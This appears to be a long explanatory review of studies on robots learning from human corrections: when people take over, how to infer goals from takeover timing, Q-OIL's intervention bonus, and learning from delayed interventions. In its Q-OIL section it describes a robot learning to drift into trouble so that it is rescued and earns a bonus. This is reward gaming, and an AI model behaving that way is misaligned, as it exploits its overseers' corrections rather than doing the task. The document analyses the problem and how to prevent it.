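Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used the full dataset to find out which features of the robot's motion prompt people to correct it. They calculated seven features at every step, all relative to the correct goal. One, called *optimality*, measures whether the latest movement made the whole route longer. Suppose the arm has travelled 40 centimetres and is 30 from the goal, a total of 70. After the next movement, it has travelled 42 and is 31 away, a total of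 73. The route is now 3 centimetres longer, so with lengths in metres, that movement scores exp(−0.03) = 0.97. A movement straight towards the goal would score 1.

A *transformer*, a neural network that processes sequences, received these features for the robot's whole planned path, including any part the robot didn't reach because the person intervened. For each step, it estimated the probability that she would have intervened by then. If the estimate is 0.30 at one step and 0.34 at the next, the probability that she intervenes at the later step is 0.04.

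The researchers compared this model, which used all seven features, with a transformer that received only optimality, which earlier work had often used to explain corrections. They repeated the test on 200 random splits of the data. The seven-feature model better predicted whether people had intervened by each step, especially when the data included late corrections. It also more accurately estimated how many trials people had corrected.

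The team then removed one feature at a time, both for corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path and for all corrections.

| Feature removed | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Direction compared with a smooth, natural path to the goal | Worse for the first 80% |
| Distance from where that smooth path would lead in a quarter of a second | Little or none |
| Direction compared with a straight line to the goal | Worse for the first 80% and 90% |
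| Direction compared with the previous step | Worse only with all corrections |
| Legibility | Little or none |
| Distance to the goal | Better for the first 70%, 80% and 90% |
| Optimality | Worse for the first 80% and 90%, and with all corrections |

No single feature was essential. Wang and colleagues conclude from the result for distance that people attend more to whether the robot is moving as expected than to how far it still has to go. People may still respond to a lack of progress, since a robot can stall at any distance from its goal. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people supervising a robot as it explored and found that novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress.

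The researchers also conclude that people's decisions depend on what the robot did earlier, not only on its current state. Their comparison shows only that several features predict corrections better than one. It does not test the effect of the robot's earlier behavior, because both transformers received the whole sequence.

### Inferring the goal from the start of a correction

If a robot could tell where a person wants the block as soon as she touches the arm, it could help her move it there. Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of her intervention makes this easier. Their *where* model uses the position and initial velocity of the gripper when she takes hold of it to predict where she will let go, and then estimates the goal from that. Their *when* model uses the transformer to calculate, for each possible goal, how likely she was to intervene at that moment. A combined model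 scores each goal by

P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(position and velocity | goal)^0.2

Suppose the robot is carrying a red block towards the blue hole and hasn't learned that the colours should match. The person moves the gripper in a direction between the red and green holes. From this movement alone, the robot gives green a probability of 0.6 and red 0.4. But the arm has been heading away from the green hole for several seconds, so she would probably have intervened earlier if green were the goal. Suppose the transformer gives an intervention at this moment a probability of 0.02 if the goal is green and 0.08 if it is red. The combined model then gives red a probability of 0.73.

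For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combined model estimated the goal more accurately than timing or movement alone. When the researchers included the latest corrections, it did worse than the *where* model. People who intervened late often took hold of the gripper close to the right hole, so its position already revealed the goal. The fixed weights probably also reduced the combined model's accuracy. The researchers had chosen a weight of 0.8 because it worked best for corrections in the first 80% of the path, and the model still relied mainly on timing when position had become the better clue.

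Late corrections were also the most common. Only 876 of the 3,585 corrections, about a quarter, began in the first 90% of the planned path, so timing helped with a minority of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether timing could help the robot learn exactly which positions let a block fall into its hole. Adding timing did not improve the model's estimates, because this time the model knew where the person had let go of the gripper, and people usually let go very close to the goal. The moment when someone grabs the arm may show that the robot is heading for the wrong hole, but not whether the block would still fit three millimetres further left. The researchers suggest that timing might help more in tasks where the end of a correction shows the goal less directly.

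### Turning one correction into preference pairs

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald returned to the 876 earlier corrections and converted each one into preference comparisons that the person never explicitly made. A neural network then learned a value for each state, using the same probit formula as for ordinary comparisons.

Suppose the robot plans to carry the red block to the blue hole in 100 steps. At step 80, the person takes hold of the arm and guides it to the red hole over 40 steps.

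The pairs from after the takeover compare her movement with the robot's remaining 20 steps. The software resamples both to 30 points and assumes she prefers each point on her path to the corresponding point on the robot's, which gives 30 pairs. A simpler version averages the value over each path and compares the two averages.

The pairs from before the takeover depend on how her opinion changed as she watched. The researchers tested two hypotheses:

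- *Steadily decreasing*: She liked each state less than the one before. Steps 1 to 80 give 79 pairs of neighbouring states, and the earlier state wins every time.
- *Peak and drop*: The robot seemed to be doing well until it started to go wrong. If the peak was at step 50, the later state wins in the first 49 pairs and the earlier state wins in the other 30.

Nobody recorded when a person's opinion peaked, so the software alternates between estimating the peak and updating the values. The researchers also tried comparing every earlier state with every later one. If the values decrease steadily, this gives 3,160 pairs in this example, of which the software used a random sample. Comparing only neighbouring states worked better under both hypotheses, which suggests that a takeover reveals more about recent changes in a person's opinion than about how she would rank all the states on the path.

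To infer the goal, the software recalculates the features for each possible goal and checks how well the resulting values explain the pairs. The pairs make sense if the goal is red, because then moving towards the blue hole made things worse and her correction made them better, but they don't make sense if the goal is blue.

Using the pairs from after the takeover means assuming that her movement was better than what the robot would have done. This assumption is reasonable when she only has to move a block to another hole, but less reliable in harder tasks. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people supervised a simulated robot, and between 51.8% and 69.9% of their corrections had a higher action value than the robot's own action.

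### Steady decline or a late drop?

Wang and Fitzgerald used the learned values for two tests. In *goal inference*, the software estimated where the block should go. In *correction forecasting*, it used up to ten seconds of past values to predict how long it would be until the person intervened. Goal errors are measured by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the estimated probabilities match the target exactly. These are the averages from the runs that the researchers used to choose their final models:

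| Source of the preference pairs | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After takeover, one comparison of whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After takeover, 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before takeover, steadily decreasing | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before takeover, peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Steadily decreasing values did better than peak-and-drop values in both tests, but this does not prove that people start losing confidence as soon as the robot moves. Training also adjusted the network to favour the correct goal, which the researchers supplied, so the values did not come only from people's implied preferences. The peak-and-drop model also had to estimate an extra unknown for every path, which gave it more chances to make errors.

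The combined model learns one set of values from the steadily decreasing pairs and another from the 30-point comparisons, and uses both. In the final comparison, it had the lowest average goal error, but was not significantly better than using either set of pairs alone. It came second in forecasting, where it was not significantly different from the steadily decreasing pairs. It did well in both tests, whereas the 30-point comparisons alone were good for inferring goals but poor for forecasting.

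The researchers then shuffled the past values before making forecasts. Errors increased significantly for five of the six models, including the combined one, so the order of the values contained useful information. The exception was the model trained on 30-point comparisons, which had learned nothing from the robot's behaviour before the takeover.

The order might help partly because steadily decreasing values track elapsed time. Most people intervened late, so a forecast based only on elapsed time might also do fairly well, but the paper does not test one. The forecasts covered only trials in which the person did intervene, and the software knew the correct goal. They therefore show how well the values predict when a correction will come, not whether it will.

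### A modified MILE and unfamiliar people

The sixth model, *MILE-2V*, was the researchers' own adaptation of MILE. It replaces MILE's two policies with two sets of values, one for what the person wants and one for what she expects from the robot. The combined model did significantly better at both goal inference and forecasting (p < 0.001).

That result is weak evidence about the original MILE, which also learns from silence. The 876 training examples included no trials that people had left uncorrected, so the only silence MILE-2V could learn from was in the steps before each takeover. Its forecasts also used only the values for what the person wanted, not those for what she expected from the robot, while the combined model used both of its sets.

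Wang and Fitzgerald also tested the models on people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combined model did not get significantly worse in either test, while MILE-2V got worse at inferring goals and the model trained on 30-point comparisons got worse at forecasting (p < 0.05 for both). The combined model seems to have learned something that holds across people. However, everyone had the same instructions to match the colours, so these tests do not show whether the model would work for people who want different things, such as a careful owner and a hurried one.

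Both 2026 papers analysed recorded corrections from one simple task. Neither used its results to train a policy, so it is unknown whether a robot that learned from timing in these ways would need fewer corrections. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) trains a policy on preferences derived from takeovers, but it applies them to states that the software predicts the robot would have reached without the takeover.

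## Stalled progress and late reactions: Q-OIL and delayed interventions

Teegavarapu and colleagues had people supervise simulated robots as they learned, which participants in the Yale study never saw. They used the participants' takeovers to test the assumptions behind methods such as HG-DAgger and RLIF. They then built a simulated supervisor from the data and designed *Q-OIL* (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), a method for learning from corrections that are often poor.

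### Eight people and 24 training runs

Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a robot arm on three simulated tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse while the robot trained with HIL-SERL. A person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps across the 24 runs.

To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its value estimates. The value V of a state is roughly 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps the expert would still need to succeed. A state 20 steps from success has a value of about 0.82.

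Progress over several steps, measured by the change in V, was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task. The quality of the robot's actions was almost the same at takeovers as elsewhere. It should have been worse at takeovers if people took over whenever their own action was clearly better, as the program in RLIF's simulations did.

This contrast may be partly arithmetic. One poor action often adds only a step or two to the task, which changes the value by 1 or 2%, while the effects of several poor actions add up. The paper also describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the result partly reflects their instructions.

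People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, and each could intervene once per tunnel. The 11 novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck, because it sometimes recovered in that time.

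### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple model of when a person takes over:

P(intervene) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

They fitted one set of numbers to all participants and tasks: k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

Because the threshold is negative, the robot must move further from success before the higher probability applies. If it was 20 steps from success nine steps ago, it must now be at least 42 steps away, perhaps because it dropped the object. If it stood still, its progress is 0, and the model gives the same probability of a takeover as for a robot that is doing well. The researchers describe people as reacting to stalls, but the fitted rule mainly detects setbacks.

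They tested the rule on human data that they had not used to fit it, alongside a rule based on single actions and a random one:

| Rule | Takeovers it predicted | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| Poor single action | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. These figures imply that it predicted a takeover about 29% of the time, while people took over about 8% of the time. The fitted probabilities are also so high that, if they apply at every step, a simulated person would have a more than 99% chance of interrupting within ten steps even if the robot was doing well.

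### Six algorithms in the same order

A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it favours the same learning algorithms as real people do. To test this, four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The algorithms were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, RLIF, and BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with copying the person's corrections. The researchers ranked them by final success, repeated the experiment with each simulated supervisor, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

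ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The progress rule scored 1.0, meaning it ranked all six algorithms in the same order as the real supervisors did. Swapping two neighbours in that ranking would have lowered the score to 0.94. The other two rules agreed less well with the supervisors. For example, the single-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, and HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers.

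Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance alone. But three of the six are closely related, since Q-OIL becomes BC+RL when its bonus is zero. The human ranking comes from only four people, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The researchers had also tuned the rule on human data from the same set of simulated tasks, and had matched the quality of the simulated corrections to people's success rates. The result supports using the rule to screen algorithms on similar tasks, but it does not show that the rule would rank other algorithms correctly or that it describes how people decide.

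The comparison also left out MILE's formula. Evidence against the single-action rule is weaker evidence against MILE, in which a person acts on what she expects the robot to do. Someone who has watched a robot stand still for nine steps will probably expect it to stay there. Teegavarapu and colleagues support their view by citing *When Bayesians take over* (2025), a study of parents. In its model, parents decide whether to take over from a struggling child partly by judging how likely the child is to succeed. A stall could make success seem less likely, so a model based on expectations and one based on progress could predict many of the same takeovers.

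### How good were the corrections?

Only 51.8% to 69.9% of the corrections had a higher value than the robot's own action. The researchers also divided the number of steps to success after the person's action by the number after the expert policy's action. The ideal ratio is 1, but the average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for complete demonstrations. The average for corrections is hard to interpret as a typical delay, because one wrong movement rarely triples the time a task takes. Steps close to the goal, dropped objects and errors in the value estimates could all raise the average.

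A score for each whole takeover is easier to interpret. It is the reduction in the number of steps left to success, divided by the number of steps the takeover lasted. Unsurprisingly, 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, the expert's rate. In 30.1% the score was negative, meaning that the robot was further from success at the end of the takeover than at the start.

The fully trained policies also tended to choose different actions from the person in the same states, with values at least as high as those of the person's actions. Since people and policies succeeded about equally often, the researchers suggest that the two had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. This raises doubt about the other figures, because if the expert policy had learned only one kind of grasp, its value estimates could be too low for a person who used another.

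The tunnel study also found that takeovers do not always help. The robot did not explore a significantly larger area after a novice intervened than it did alone (p = 0.13), but it did after more experienced people intervened (p < 0.001). Yet the novices were as confident in their interventions as the most experienced group (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10). Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants all had teleoperation experience, so a newcomer's corrections might be worse than theirs.

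### A bonus for the person's steps

Q-OIL treats a correction as worth trying and uses the task reward to judge whether it was good. The robot receives an ordinary reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus b for each step under human control.

The difficulty is that action values pass rewards back to earlier steps. If a takeover earns a bonus, the mistake that led to it can start to look valuable. Q-OIL prevents this by learning two estimates, which it trains towards these targets:

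- task estimate: reward + γ × (task estimate at the next step)
- optimistic estimate: reward + bonus + γ × (task estimate at the next step)

Here γ is the discount for delay. The policy selects actions with a high optimistic estimate. But because both targets use the task estimate for the next step, the bonus doesn't propagate to earlier steps.

Suppose the trip with the mug has three states: the start, near the laptop and past the laptop. From the start, the robot can stay on course and go straight past the laptop, or it can drift towards it. If it drifts, the owner takes over and steers the mug past. Delivering the mug then earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.2, the values are:

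| State and action | Task estimate | Single estimate with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: stay on course | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Start: drift | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Near the laptop: steer past (owner) | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Past the laptop: deliver | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single estimate, drifting has a higher value (0.99) than staying on course (0.90), so the robot learns to get into trouble in order to be rescued. With two estimates, it stays on course but still values the owner's movement if it ends up near the laptop. Even a small bonus can make drifting more attractive. With the researchers' discount of 0.99, a one-step detour lowers the value so little that any bonus above 0.01 would be enough in this example, and they used 0.025.

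In simulated tests, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Q-OIL's success rate hardly changed, but the success rate with a single estimate fell as the bonus grew. On a simple grid, the single estimate raised the value of every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck before reaching the goal.

The bonus is meant to fade as people intervene less. It is attached to the recorded step rather than to the movement itself, so if the robot later steers past the laptop nine times without help, those nine steps earn no bonus and the average bonus for that movement falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Q-OIL also copies the person's actions directly, but with a weight of only about 0.1.

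Every step under human control earns the same bonus, however reliable the person is at that point. SiLRI, the method introduced in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), instead follows people more closely in states where they act consistently, much as BEE does for each direction of movement. In 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, people moved consistently when they picked it up but inconsistently where the task required precision. SiLRI took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach a 90% success rate.

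### Tests with people and physical robots

In the 48 runs with four supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress, while RLIF and HIL-SERL made little in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. In further simulations, most methods did well when a perfect expert provided the corrections, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest simulated experts.

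One person then supervised a physical Franka arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. The paper reports success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. They first trained the model on 25 demonstrations of each task. They then left it unchanged, while a small network learned adjustments to its actions from practice and takeovers. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, the strongest alternative:

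| Task | Full success, BC+RL | Full success, Q-OIL | Training under human control, BC+RL | Training under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or passing the test tube from one arm to the other. Q-OIL's advantage came in the harder second part. The gap on the bottle task, measured over 30 test trials per method, is too large to be luck in testing. The coffee task had ten trials per method, and two equally good policies would differ by as much as these did about 18% of the time. Each result also seems to come from a single training run, so another run or supervisor could produce a different gap.

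### Why late takeovers teach the wrong lesson

A bonus for the owner's steps can teach the robot how to get away from the laptop, but not when it should have turned. Copying those steps has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of the safety driver who brakes just before a collision.

Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor, to measure how much late takeovers harm learning. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of expert data that differed in how late the takeovers came. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

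Expert Intervention Learning penalises the steps just before a takeover, but if the person reacts late, the bad steps may have begun much earlier. Zhu and colleagues tried labelling all of the last 30 steps as bad, but this worked poorly because many of them were fine.

### Turning reported delay into comparisons

Their method, *Learning from Delayed Interventions*, asks the person how late she was. She can answer after the session, and she chooses from four levels instead of estimating seconds:

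1. The robot had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash and needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or she took over too late to prevent it.

The method assumes that errors add up over a stretch of driving, and that the person takes over when the total passes her current tolerance level. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover at level 2, but she didn't take over in stretch B at level 1 or in stretch C at level 3. The errors in A total more than 2 and those in B no more than 1, so A must be worse than B. The errors in C could total anything from 0 to 3, so the method draws no conclusion about whether A or C is worse.

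A neural network learns a cost for each step from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula with total costs in place of rewards. Nobody has to say which step in A caused the takeover. If the car drove normally for the first half of A, similar steps will also appear in many stretches without takeovers, so the network can learn to give them a low cost.

Comparisons alone worked badly, so the researchers added a second training signal. They changed the person's own actions by random amounts and trained the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. The policy then learned to copy the person where she was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

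### Results on the road

People supervised a simulated car on a motorway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. An attempt ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Test | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | Learning from Delayed Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: distance travelled | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Motorway: ended early | 85% | 100% | 34% |
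| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: ended early | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection: completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection: ended early | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The large gain on the motorway required more than 2,200 interventions, far more than a household user would provide. The method also had extra data from unsupervised attempts, but even without that data, only 50% of its attempts ended early. On the humanoid, with 150 interventions, it achieved an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 3,739 for a method that used explicit comparisons. Its lead over the comparison-based method is small relative to the variation in the results.

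The researchers gave the supervisors a target level of delay for each attempt, then asked how late they had really been. When the software used the targets instead of the supervisors' reports, the share of motorway attempts that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. The paper does not say how many people supervised the car or how experienced they were, so it is unclear whether novices could judge their own delays equally well.

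Supervisors of the simulated car reacted late partly on purpose, to meet the targets, and partly without meaning to. Zhu and colleagues raised the targets as the car improved, on the theory that people trust a better robot and watch it less closely. In the Yale study, however, people corrected the more competent robot earlier.

### One takeover, four interpretations

In the earlier example, the mug robot drifts from step 46 to step 60, and its owner controls it from step 61 to step 80. The four methods learn different things from this trip:

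| Method | Robot's steps before the takeover | Owner's steps | Assumption about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −1 for step 60, which also lowers the value of earlier steps | No penalty | She tends to take over when the robot acts badly |
| MILE | Evidence that her action was not yet better enough than the one she expected | Copied | At each moment, she weighs the expected benefit of taking over against the effort |
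| Q-OIL | Ordinary task reward only | Bonus and some copying | Her actions are worth trying, but may not be the best |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | Costlier as a group than comparable stretches without a takeover | Copied | Her actions are right, and she knows how late she was |

Suppose that instead of drifting, the robot stops beside the laptop at step 46 and starts to move away at step 60, just as its owner loses patience and takes hold of it. RLIF puts the whole penalty on the move away, which is the robot's first sensible action in 15 steps. MILE can attribute the takeover to her expectation that the robot would keep standing still. Learning from Delayed Interventions spreads the blame over the whole stretch, and other stretches can then show that standing still was the problem. Q-OIL lowers its task estimate only because the delivery took longer, and does not use the timing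 of the takeover to judge the robot.

When the owner's correction is clumsy, the methods differ in how they use her steps. MILE and Learning from Delayed Interventions train the robot to copy them. RLIF does not, but it also doesn't favour one way of avoiding takeovers over another. Pronovost and colleagues proved that, in the limit where avoiding takeovers comes before everything else, RLIF amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of zero for every behaviour that avoids them. Q-OIL can improve on her correction because it has a task reward, but someone has to supply that reward. For the pen-in-bowl task, the researchers used a classifier that detected when the pen was in the bowl.

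A task reward of this kind measures only whether the job got done. Suppose the owner takes over because the mug is tilting more than she likes, although no coffee would have spilled. RLIF and MILE treat her takeover as a reason to carry the mug differently. Q-OIL gives her level grip a temporary bonus, but as the bonus fades, the robot has little incentive to keep the mug level if tilting it delivers the coffee sooner.
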